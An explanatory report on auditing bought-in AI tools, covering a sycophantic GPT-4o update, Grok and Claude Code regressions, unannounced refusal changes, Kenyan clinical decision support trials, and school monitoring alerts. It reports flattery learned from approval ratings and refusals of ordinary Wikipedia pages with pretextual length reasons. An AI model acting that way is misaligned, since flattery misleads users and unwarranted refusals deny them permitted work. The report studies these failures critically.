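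An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 70% of the weight and user ratings have 30%, the frank reply wins by 0.71 to 0.69. Changing only the weights, to 60% and 40%, makes the flattering reply win by 0.72 to 0.68. A later section discusses the problems with combined scores.

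Before release, OpenAI's *offline evaluations*, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good. So did the *A/B test*, which gave the new model to a small share of users and compared their ratings and usage with other users'. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, but also subjects such as suicide and health. No test in the release process measured sycophancy.

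The warning came from expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model. Some said that this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although they were more worried about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against its favourable numbers and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. Thumbs-up ratings were used in both training and testing the model, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to pass. Users also rated replies just after reading them, before they could know whether the advice was good. The pupils in Turkey who thought GPT Tutor had improved their exam marks made a similar mistake.

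OpenAI then changed its release process. It said it would block a release over faults in behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results were good. It added tests for sycophancy, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates. It had not announced the April update because it expected users to notice little difference.

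### Quieter faults in 2026

Later incidents were less offensive and took longer to fix. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces complaints about its programming assistant to three changes. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the assistant faster. On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions. On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that limited most final replies to 100 words.

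The prompt line had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic removed lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests only after users complained. One of those tests showed a 3% drop. The three faults affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline, and at first staff could not tell the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and it has added a waiting period and a gradual release for changes that might make the model less capable.

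OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The rise came from training an optional "Nerdy" personality with a reward that favoured metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", so the word was about 80 times as common there as elsewhere. Training then spread the habit to replies that did not use the personality. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and picked up the habit too. The harm was trivial, but a chatbot's advice could slowly get worse in the same way without any single release looking alarming.

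### Watching a service from outside

The companies could examine their own prompts and training data, but a school or clinic that buys the service sees only its answers. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) tested how much an outsider can learn from those answers. Their system, AI Watchman, repeatedly sends the same material to commercial models and records what they refuse.

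The researchers chose 421 social topics, mostly from the Pew Research Center's list, and matched them to 3,121 Wikipedia pages. They used the same version of each page in every run. Every two weeks, the system asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to repeat each page. DeepSeek's model also got a Chinese translation. Every week, it sent the pages to OpenAI's moderation service, a separate filter. The refusal rate was the share of pages that a model explicitly declined to repeat.

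Overall refusal rates were low in summer 2025, from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1, but the rates on some subjects changed suddenly. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from zero to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% shortly afterwards. OpenAI announced none of these changes. The moderation service, by contrast, stayed constant between public updates.

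These percentages are based on few pages. The rise to 20% for GPT-5 came from two, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". Models' responses also vary between runs, so Dai and colleagues sent some pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times. It refused "History of abortion" every time and an unrelated page, "Skilled worker", never. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular runs. If the chance of refusal is 75%, two runs will disagree 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5% of the time even when nothing has changed. The repeated runs make it likely that refusals on abortion really changed, but the Israel result has less support.

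Refusals alone also cannot show why a model changed. Dai and colleagues note that Texas was passing a bill against abortion medication that week, but they say any link is speculation. Most of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the page, even though the model repeated hundreds of longer pages. The refusal rate also leaves out evasive answers. For example, when the researchers asked DeepSeek's model to repeat a text about Taiwan, it once produced a statement that Taiwan is an "inalienable part of China".

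The main lesson for institutions is that naming a model in a contract doesn't keep its behaviour constant. GPT-4.1 kept its name while its behaviour changed. A history teacher whose class was studying the Middle East could have found that a lesson that worked in mid-August failed two weeks later, without any notice.

An institution that buys direct access to the model instead of a finished chatbot avoids some of these surprises because it writes its own system prompt. Anthropic's three faults did not affect customers with this kind of access. The Decoder reports that a business version of Grok without the public version's prompt edits gave much more neutral answers to political questions. But direct access does not protect a customer from changes to the model itself, since Dai and colleagues also tested the models that way.

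### Change control for a bought-in chatbot

*Change control* means rules about who may change a live system, what they must check first and how they can undo the change. Five steps follow from these cases. An institution can carry out all of them for its own prompt, filter and policy, but only some for the vendor's model.

**The configuration record should keep a version of every part.** xAI would have needed to save the complete text that Grok received, including anything that other code added. Comparing the text from before and after 11 pm on 7 July would have revealed the old instructions at once, though xAI would still have needed ablation to find out which lines caused the problem. In May, xAI could restore the earlier prompt because a copy had been saved. A version record would not have stopped either change from going live. ChatGPT's customers would have learned little from one in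 April, because OpenAI did not announce the update in advance.

**A second person should review each edit.** xAI already had this rule in May, but somebody got round it, so the software itself has to reject unapproved edits. For a school, this might mean that the teacher who writes the prompt cannot publish it alone. A reviewer who read only the prompt file would still have missed the July fault, because the change was in other code. Anthropic's memory bug got past several human and automated reviews. Review would also have done little about GPT-4o, because each change looked beneficial on its own.

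A *regression test* is a fixed set of questions asked before and after a change to show whether it has made anything worse. The New York Times later ran a similar test on Grok, The Decoder reports, asking it 41 political questions under the different prompts that xAI had published. By 11 July, the edits had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions. In May, almost any set of ordinary questions would have exposed the fault if run after the 3:15 am change. Catching the July fault required harder tests, such as threads that already contained hateful posts. GPT-4o's fault called for tests of flattery, such as a weak essay whose author hopes to hear that it is brilliant.

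An auditor can compare two runs by counting only the questions whose result changed. Suppose 14 of 200 answers go from acceptable to unacceptable after an edit and four go the other way. If the edit had made no difference, changes in both directions would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time, so the edit deserves a closer look. Questions with unstable answers need several runs each. The auditor should also keep the results from the first version as well as the latest, because gradual changes can be too small to detect between consecutive versions.

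Small test sets will miss small faults. An auditor would need over 4,000 questions for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 47% correct, if the two versions answer different questions. Dai and colleagues estimate that running their whole system weekly costs about $11,000 to $14,000 a year, and repeating each question could make that a hundred times higher. A school can manage a few dozen questions about the harms it fears most, repeated ten times each.

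**Releasing to a few users first** would have limited the damage in both Grok cases, since the faults were obvious within hours, although whoever got round the review in May might have skipped this step too. OpenAI did try the GPT-4o update on a small group, but this didn't prevent the problem because the group liked the update. A pilot needs people who read the conversations and look for specific faults, as well as ratings. A small pilot can also miss rare harms. If one conversation in 1,000 goes badly, a pilot of 500 conversations has a 39% chance of including at least one. An institution can pilot its own prompt in two classes, but it usually can't hold back a vendor's update from the other classes.

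**Record the time to detection and to reversal.** The companies' accounts, with Platformer's for May, give these times:

| Change | Went live | Withdrawn or fixed | Time live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok: South Africa instruction | 14 May 2025 | Exact time not given | A few hours |
| Grok: old instructions | 7 July 2025 | 8 July | 16 hours |
| GPT-4o: sycophantic model | 24 April 2025 | About 29 April | About 5 days |
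| Claude Code: less reasoning | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 days |
| Claude Code: memory bug | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 days |
| Claude Code: length limit | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 days |

Companies fixed faults fastest when the faults embarrassed them in public. A homework chatbot that has started giving away slightly too many answers is more like the Claude Code cases, and a school that relies on complaints might not find out for a month.

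In July, xAI noticed the bad replies in the morning but did not disable Grok until about 3 pm, at least three hours later. Disabling it before investigating would have spared users those hours. OpenAI took two or three days to recognise its problem, then another day to restore the old model after deciding to do so.

A school cannot restore a vendor's old model, but it can turn the chatbot off, go back to its own previous prompt or switch to another supplier. It should decide in advance who may take these steps without asking permission, including at weekends, and hold a timed practice once a term.

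## Training the users: clinical decision support in Kenyan clinics

Change control covers what an institution does to its software, but the software's benefit also depends on whether people use it and what they do with its answers. Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, has helped researchers measure both. Its clinics handle more than 1,000 visits a day. Most patients see a *clinical officer*, who has three years of medical training and a one-year internship, and often has no senior colleague to consult. In 2024 Penda gave these officers AI Consult, a tool that sends the patient's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o and returns comments on the care, though the officer still makes every decision.

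### A button that officers had to press

The first version, introduced in February 2024, replied only when the officer clicked a button in the patient's electronic record and chose a type of advice. Penda's quality team audited 100 randomly selected cases, scoring each reply from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that 64 replies scored 5, 21 scored 4 and 14 scored 3. The team found no unsafe advice, though one case had too little documentation to judge.

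A later review, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), was less favourable. A panel of Kenyan physicians examined 1,469 consultations from July to September 2024 and judged that 115 replies (7.8%) contained potentially harmful recommendations, most often an inappropriate medicine. The panel classed 37 of these as major concerns. Follow-up reviews found that no patient had come to harm as a result.

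Finding nothing in 99 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. If the true rate were 7.8%, a sample that size would miss every case only about three times in 10,000, so chance does not explain the gap. The reviewers probably applied different standards, and Penda's team was judging its own employer's tool. The panel's figure may also be too high. One physician raised 10 of the 37 major concerns, and a recheck found that many of the 37 were matters of judgement. If only major concerns count, the rate is 2.5%, and a sample of 99 would miss them all about 8% of the time. Such an audit needs a written definition of harm, with examples, and some reviewers from outside the institution.

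Officers often did not press the button. Korom and colleagues put use of the first version at about 60% of visits. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports from system logs that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months. The two figures may cover different months or kinds of visit, so a report on uptake should define the months and visits included. In September 2024, officers used the tool in 81% of consultations at one clinic and 41% at another.

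Obong'o and colleagues also interviewed staff. Some officers had feared that the tool would replace them, but training and support from coworkers gradually persuaded them to accept it. Several used it only for complex or unclear cases. A button that officers can choose to press is therefore a weak safeguard, because an officer who is confident but wrong sees no reason to press it.

Users' ratings did not reveal the problems either. Officers rated 31% of the replies, and 99.5% of those ratings were a thumbs-up.

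Officers who asked for advice changed nothing in response in 62% of the consultations that the panel reviewed. Harmful advice appeared at least partly in the final notes in 67 of 115 cases (58%). By contrast, there was a safety concern with the officer's first notes in 547 cases, and the tool helped to reduce the risk in only 118 of them (22%). This difference may not mean that officers preferred bad advice. Some of the harmful replies endorsed a mistake that the officer had already made, so the final notes would match the advice even if the officer changed nothing.

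### Alerts that appear without a request

Penda's second version, from January 2025, runs in the background of every visit. The record has separate fields for the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines. When an officer finishes typing in one and moves on, the software sends GPT-4o the notes so far, with a system prompt written for that stage. GPT-4o replies in less than three seconds on average with a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

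| Colour | Meaning | What the officer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick |
| Yellow | Moderate concern | A bell, which the officer may open or ignore |
| Red | Safety-critical problem | A pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing |

After acknowledging a red alert, the officer can still leave the decision as it is.

Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. The green tick was also a late addition. Without it, officers waited in case an alert was coming.

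The main danger was *alert fatigue*, the tendency to ignore all alerts after seeing too many unhelpful ones. Penda controlled the number of red alerts through the prompt, using written rules and worked examples instead of a numerical cut-off. The examples taught the model to give a red alert for missing vital signs, such as the breathing rate of a child with a cough and difficulty breathing. In early tests, the model gave too many red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. The gaps were reasonable to point out, but filling them all would have required much fuller notes than officers normally wrote, so Penda raised the threshold for a red alert. A line in the prompt for clinical notes, labelled "Dialed-up threshold", tells the model not to give a red alert for a missing sexual history when the patient has a mild sore throat.

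A threshold written in words is easy to adjust, but a new model could interpret the same words more strictly and produce more alerts. The rules can also conflict. The published prompt for vital signs lists a breathing complaint with no recorded breathing rate under yellow in one place and under red in another. An auditor could find this conflict by reading the prompt, then test which colour the model gives.

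The prompt also contains corrections from users. Officers told Obong'o and colleagues that the first version sometimes mistook Zefcolin, a local cough syrup, for an antibiotic, so the second version's prompt explains what Zefcolin is.

### Coaching officers to act on the alerts

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the officers at 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran in *shadow mode*, generating and storing alerts without displaying them. Penda could therefore count alerts in both groups.

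Its managers most closely watched the *left in red* rate, the share of visits in which the last check at any stage was still red. If an officer corrects the problem, the software runs the check again and will probably return yellow or green. A high rate can mean that officers did not see the alerts, did not read them or disagreed with them.

February was an induction period, with training at the start but no organised follow-up. At first, officers who could see the alerts left about as many visits in red as officers who could not. Penda reviewed the red alerts, found them generally sound, and in March began what it called *active deployment*. Colleagues who already used the tool well coached the others at each clinic. Penda told officers their left-in-red rates and how these compared with their colleagues' rates, which surprised many of them. It also recognised officers and clinics that used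 the tool well. Some officers had been writing their notes after the patient collected the medicine, so coaches asked them to type during the visit.

| Share of visits | Alerts visible, at the start | Alerts visible, at the end | Alerts hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left in red | 35–40% | 20% | About 40% |
| First check red | 45% | 35% | 45–50% |

The fall in the second row suggests that officers had begun to avoid mistakes before the software pointed them out. But nobody then tested them without the tool, as the exam in Turkey tested pupils. The officers may have learned better medicine, or they may partly have learned to write notes that the model would not flag.

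Coaching did not help every officer. Officers who already acted on most alerts improved until they left almost no visits in red. Among those who left the highest share of visits in red, that share rose again towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suggest that these officers had lost interest in the tool. A clinic-wide average would not have shown this, so an auditor should check each officer's figures.

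### Did the coaching improve care?

The study covered 106 officers and 39,849 visits by the paper's headline count, although its two groups add up to 39,579 visits. To measure the quality of care, 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. They did not know that the study concerned an AI tool. The table gives the reduction in errors among officers who could see the alerts, compared with those who could not.

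| Type of error | Induction (95% interval) | Active deployment (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% (5 to 27) | 32% (22 to 41) |
| Tests | 14% (3 to 24) | 10% (1 to 19) |
| Diagnosis | 6% (−6 to 17) | 16% (7 to 24) |
| Treatment | 4% (−3 to 11) | 13% (7 to 18) |

These are relative reductions. They imply that during active deployment about 49% of visits with visible alerts contained a treatment error, compared with 57% of visits without them. For diagnostic errors, the figures are about 29% and 35%.

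Most of the gains were larger after coaching began, but during February Penda also rewrote prompts, adjusted thresholds and fixed a fault that had been delaying the replies. Officers had also gained a month's practice. Shadow mode rules out the possibility that Penda merely made the model more lenient, because that would have lowered the left-in-red rate in both groups, but it cannot separate the effect of coaching from that of faster, more reliable alerts.

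The difference between the two periods is also uncertain. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that chance alone would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time for treatment errors and 18% for diagnostic errors. To isolate the effect of the coaching, Penda would have had to finish the tool first, give it to all the officers and then randomly choose which of them to coach.

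The physicians also saw only the notes, and officers with the tool wrote longer ones. Some of the improvement, particularly in history-taking, may therefore be better record-keeping. But care clearly improved in some cases too, as when an officer removed an unnecessary antibiotic from a small child's prescription after a red alert. Visits with the tool took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

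Korom and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate the notes. Its ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. One possible reason is that officers had spent weeks adapting their notes to another OpenAI model. An institution that uses a language model to grade the effects of using one may overstate the benefit in the same way. OpenAI funded this study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians, which is a reason to want independent evidence.

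Penda's staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, seven of them about patients whose officers had the tool. The tool's advice did not cause harm in any of these cases. One report concerned an infant who died during the induction period after coming in with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. The software had generated several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Penda could not establish whether the officer saw them, because red alerts did not yet appear reliably and the software was not recording acknowledgements. An audit needs a log that records which alerts the model generated, which ones reached the screen and when somebody acknowledged them.

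### A trial that followed the patients

In the 2025 study, 3.8% of patients whose officers had the tool were not feeling better eight days later, compared with 4.3% of other patients. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients had not answered the follow-up call. A second team (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) then ran a trial whose main measure was patients' outcomes. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025. They published the results in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*.

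Research assistants telephoned patients after 3 and 14 days without knowing which group each patient was in. Six Kenyan family physicians then decided whether treatment had failed. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death.

The physicians also rated 2,000 sets of notes. With AI Consult, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. But the rate of treatment failure did not differ significantly. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%).

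After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure in the trial were 23% lower with the tool, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, which includes no effect. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported this as a 23% decrease in failures, although the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool. The adjusted odds can be lower while the raw rate is higher because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it, while another contributed 90 and 585. If failures were more common at clinics where more patients had the tool, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was.

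The organisers added no incentives to use the tool, and officers often did not follow its advice fully. Both may have reduced the difference between the groups. The physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them (the next section covers the precision of alerts). Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The physicians thought the officer's response was unjustified in 72% of cases, so officers left a good deal of sound advice unused. The trial had no coached group, so it is unknown whether coaching would have improved outcomes.

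The trial also began four days after Penda's earlier rollout ended, with a new random allocation. Some officers in the group without AI Consult had therefore probably just spent eleven weeks using it. If they had learned anything lasting from it, their patients would have benefited too. A configuration error briefly gave the tool to some officers who were not supposed to have it. The organisers corrected this, but a configuration record should capture such changes.

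### Why rare outcomes need so many patients

The main analysis included 9,347 patients, but the precision of the result is limited because there were only 196 treatment failures. If the tool made no difference, we would expect about 98 failures in each group. Chance alone would usually put a group's count between 79 and 117, so the observed counts of 102 and 94 are weak evidence either way.

Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from p₁ to p₂, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Each group then needs roughly

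n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

patients. The difference between the rates is squared, so halving it makes the required number about four times larger. The trial's planners multiplied the result by 1.5 because patients of the same officer, like pupils in the same class, tend to have similar results.

| Fall in failure rate | Patients per group | With the allowance for shared officers |
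|---|---|---|
| 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 3,500 |
| 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 | 16,200 |
| 2.0% to 1.8% | 73,200 | 109,700 |

The planners chose a sample large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, which is a large effect to expect from a tool that only gives advice. Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Hospital admissions and deaths were rarer than treatment failures, affecting 0.3% of patients with the tool and 0.4% without it.

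Better decisions may also help fewer patients than expected. Denniston, another of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many conditions in primary care clear up without treatment. The 2025 study implied about 72 fewer treatment errors per 1,000 visits. If one in 50 of those errors led to treatment failure, a figure invented for illustration, the tool would prevent one or two failures per 1,000 visits. The trial could reliably detect only a reduction of about ten or more.

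The result is therefore compatible with either a small benefit to patients or none. It makes a very large benefit unlikely, at least in clinics that had regular audits and feedback before the tool was introduced.

Patient outcomes can mislead in other ways. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines later sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Patients given inappropriate medicines may have been satisfied because they got the medicine they wanted. If a clinic had counted seeking care elsewhere as a failure, it would have rewarded poor prescribing.

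### Four records instead of one

An improvement at one step between the software and the patient can fail to produce an improvement at the next. The second version of AI Consult checked every eligible visit, but officers at first left as many problems unresolved as colleagues who saw no alerts. Once officers responded to alerts more often, independent physicians found fewer errors in their notes. The later trial again found better decisions, but no clear improvement in patients' health. An audit should therefore record uptake, response to alerts, decision quality and patient outcomes separately.

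| Quantity | What to record | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Uptake | Share of visits in which the officer received advice, by officer and clinic | Whether the officer acted on it |
| Response to alerts | Which alerts the officer saw, acknowledged and resolved | Whether the advice was right |
| Decision quality | Ratings of a random sample by outside experts who do not know who used the tool | Whether patients recovered |
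| Patient outcomes | Follow-up calls, return visits, admissions and deaths | Small effects, unless the sample is very large |

The software can supply the figures for uptake and response every week. Expert ratings cost more, so a clinic might commission them every few months and after a major change. To measure rare outcomes, the clinic will usually have to pool its data with other clinics, while still investigating each serious incident as it happens. A later section covers how to choose and combine these measures.

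When officers respond to few alerts, the auditor should check the quality of the alerts before recommending more training, as Penda did before it started coaching. If the alerts had been poor, coaching would have lowered the left-in-red rate while making care worse. Full compliance is the wrong target even for a good tool, because officers need to feel free to reject bad advice. In the trial, the physicians judged the advice in about 4% of red alerts to be unsafe or inappropriate.

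Even a configuration record listing everyone trained would not have shown when Penda's coaching began. The officers had their initial training at the start of the rollout, so the list would have been the same in February and March. The training entry should also include who received coaching, how often, and whether they saw their own results.

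## Incident logs and alerts: monitoring software in US schools

Most of the red alerts in the Kenyan clinics were justified, partly because clinical notes often contain something worth correcting. Many American schools use alerts to find signs in pupils' writing that one of them is about to hurt themselves or somebody else. These signs are much rarer, so even good software will raise mostly false alarms, and it may still miss a real case. A school can find out how well its own monitoring works only if it records what happened after each alert.

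### Gaggle in Lawrence, Kansas

The school district in Lawrence, Kansas, signed a $162,000 contract in 2023 with Gaggle, a company that monitors pupils' school accounts, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district ceases its use of student-monitoring software Gaggle* (2025). From 20 November 2023 the software ran day and night. It searched what pupils typed, sent and looked up, as well as their pictures, videos, attachments and links, using a combination of AI and human moderators. The Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students' computer use has 'inundated' district* gives three levels of severity:

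| Level | Content | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | Minor offences, such as swearing | No alert, but Gaggle kept the data for possible review |
| Questionable content | Less urgent concerns | Non-urgent alert to the school's administrators |
| Potential student situation | Signs of suicide, violence, drug abuse or harassment | Immediate phone call, text and email; a member of staff investigated |

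In the first few weeks Gaggle made 408 detections and sent 188 alerts, nine of them urgent. The launch went badly, mainly because of training. Administrators had a day-long session a week beforehand, but mental health staff were not part of it, and some began receiving alerts without knowing what they were. People who had expected an occasional alert got them at all hours. Kansas law also requires a parent's consent before a mental health evaluation, so staff who received a warning about suicide could do little until they reached the family. The superintendent apologised to staff but said he believed some alerts had saved lives.

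In *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, an Associated Press investigation, Lurye (2025) analysed ten months of the district's records. Gaggle had raised more than 1,200 alerts, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues. Homework caused over 200 of the false alarms.

By the district's judgement, Gaggle's precision was a little over one-third, far better than that of the district's old keyword filter, which produced 546,572 detections in the few weeks after Gaggle's launch. But the alerts that officials took seriously may have ranged from a bad week to an emergency. The district says the software detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. The figures also leave out any dangers that Gaggle missed.

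Gaggle wrongly flagged pictures by pupils in a photography class as nudity, and administrators called the pupils to the principal's office. The software had already deleted the pictures from their school accounts, so the pupils had to use copies on their own devices to show that the alarm was false. The district later adjusted the settings. Another pupil set off an alert by editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

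What happens to a pupil after an alert, even a mistaken one, depends on the rules around the software. In Tennessee in August 2023, Gaggle flagged a 13-year-old girl's offensive joke to friends about killing Mexicans. The state had just passed a law requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police. Officers arrested her that morning and, her mother says, strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. Gaggle's chief executive said the school had not used the software as intended. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 cases of involuntary hospitalisation.

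### The students' lawsuit

Nine current and former pupils, some of them student journalists, sued the Lawrence district in August 2025. They allege that the monitoring violated their First Amendment right to free speech and their Fourth Amendment protection against unreasonable searches. The Budget (2025), Lawrence High School's newspaper, reports that, according to the complaint, work by art and journalism pupils was flagged and seized. *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026) reports that administrators had agreed to exempt the journalists from monitoring, but that the plaintiffs say the exemption never took effect.

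The district let the Gaggle contract end that summer and asked the court to dismiss the case, partly for that reason. According to Smith's *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit*, it did not tell the court that it had moved to ManagedMethods, which offers the same kind of surveillance of pupils' devices, files, emails and accounts. The school board never voted on the switch. Pupils requested records about it in October 2025 and got none for months. In April 2026, Judge Kathryn Vratil ruled that the district had broken the state's open records law, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge finds Lawrence school district violated open records law* (2026). She also removed the school board and individual administrators from the case and dismissed the graduates' requests for an injunction. In July she ordered the district to pay about $113,000 towards the pupils' legal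 costs.

The district argues that it needs such software to comply with child-safety laws. The case against it is due for a jury trial in January 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the monitoring was lawful. The school board has disbanded its AI committee, which met four times and recommended no specific policy, according to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district's AI committee disbanded with no specific policy recommendations* (2026). Because the district has changed software, the Associated Press figures don't show how often its current system, ManagedMethods, is wrong.

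### Alerts that did not arrive

Parents who rely on ChatGPT for Teens may receive too few alerts, whereas Lawrence's staff received too many. OpenAI launched this version of ChatGPT on 18 August 2026. It relies on prompts, filters and settings rather than a separate model, and the company turns these on for accounts it believes belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. A parent can link an account to the teenager's and should then get a message if a conversation suggests serious danger. When the software detects possible self-harm, OpenAI has a small trained team review the case before it contacts the parent. In *Introducing parental controls*, OpenAI accepts that it will sometimes raise a false alarm and says this is better than staying silent.

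Common Sense Media, an American advocacy group, tested these protections through its Youth AI Safety Institute. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) covers more than 4,000 prompts, about half of them from before the launch. To test the alerts, the researchers created more than a dozen free accounts with no history and linked each to a parent's account. Testers played four teenagers in crisis: one suicidal, one injuring herself and two with eating disorders. Each conversation disclosed the danger explicitly and lasted a set time, from under five minutes to an hour, but none produced an alert.

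The institute's longer tests produced four alerts. Before the launch, testers sent 990 prompts over several weeks from the account of a supposed 13-year-old. Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 541 of the prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline number. These prompts produced two alerts, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after it. After the launch, testers sent 450 prompts from a different account, 251 of them serious, and two alerts arrived within OpenAI's target of an hour. Neither of these alerts told the parent when the conversation took place.

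OpenAI disputes the results. It told the institute that alerts take about three hours to start working after a parent and teenager link their accounts, and then added this to a help page. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) quotes the company as saying most of the testing may have finished before the controls were active. The institute checked, found that some of the new accounts had passed the three-hour mark and others had not, and stood by its interpretation.

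On that interpretation, alerts depend on a history of worrying conversations rather than on how serious a single one is. The evidence is not enough to choose between this and OpenAI's explanation. The accounts that produced alerts had weeks of such history, but they had also been linked to a parent for weeks, and they were paid accounts while the new ones were free. OpenAI also did not turn on alerts for eating disorders until 10 September, so earlier conversations about them could not have triggered one.

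The institute doesn't say how many new accounts were past the three-hour mark, and those are the relevant cases. If there were six, and none produced an alert, the true chance of an alert could still be as high as 39%. Even that would be a poor safeguard. And if OpenAI is right, a parent who links the accounts during a crisis gets no alerts for the first three hours.

The institute also examined what ChatGPT told the teenagers. Of 201 prompts that called for a crisis resource, 77% got one before the launch and 74% after it, while the share that got a hotline number fell from 33% to 23%. Yet ChatGPT offered a resource in 27 of 30 conversations about ADHD where the psychiatrists saw no need for one. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that its larger data show more hotline information reaching under-18s over the period. Both results can be true, because a count of hotline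 messages rises if ChatGPT shows them to more teenagers who don't need them. Such a count therefore cannot replace a detection rate. It is hard to tell what caused the fall in the institute's tests, because the model may have changed between the two rounds as well as the settings.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose pupils in a large district send 1,000,000 messages, of which 100 show a real danger. The software detects 90% of the dangers and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless messages. It raises 90 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so its precision is 90/1,090, or about 8%. That precision is no better than in the earlier example, where the false positive rate was ten times higher, because real dangers are also ten times rarer here.

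In general, if p is the share of messages that show a real danger, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then

precision = dp / [dp + f(1 − p)]

Here p is only one in 10,000, so precision depends mostly on the false positive rate, f. Perfect detection would raise precision only from 8% to 9%, while cutting f by 90% would raise it to 47%.

A vendor can reduce false alerts by setting a stricter threshold, but the software will then usually miss more of the messages it should flag. The table compares three hypothetical detectors on the same million messages.

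| Detector | Detection rate | False positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision | Dangers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% | 10 |
| Stricter threshold | 60% | 0.01% | 60 | 100 | 38% | 40 |
| Better software | 90% | 0.015% | 90 | 150 | 38% | 10 |

The stricter threshold and the better software have the same precision, but the stricter threshold misses four times as many dangers. Lawrence knew that slightly more than a third of its alerts were real, but it could not have told from that figure alone which of the two it had.

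Missed dangers are hard to find by reading unflagged messages at random. The original detector leaves ten among almost 999,000 unflagged messages, so a reviewer who read 1,000 of those would have about a 1% chance of finding one. Sending invented messages from test accounts, as the institute did, works better. When staff learn of a crisis from a parent, a friend or a hospital, they can also check whether the software flagged anything beforehand.

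Human screening removes many false alerts before anyone acts on them. If a moderator dismisses 90% of the false alerts and mistakenly dismisses 5% of the true ones, about 86 true and 100 false alerts remain, which raises precision to 46%. But reading 1,090 alerts at ten minutes each takes about 180 hours. A reviewer who sees eleven false alarms for every real one may also start dismissing alerts too quickly, the alert fatigue that Penda worked to avoid.

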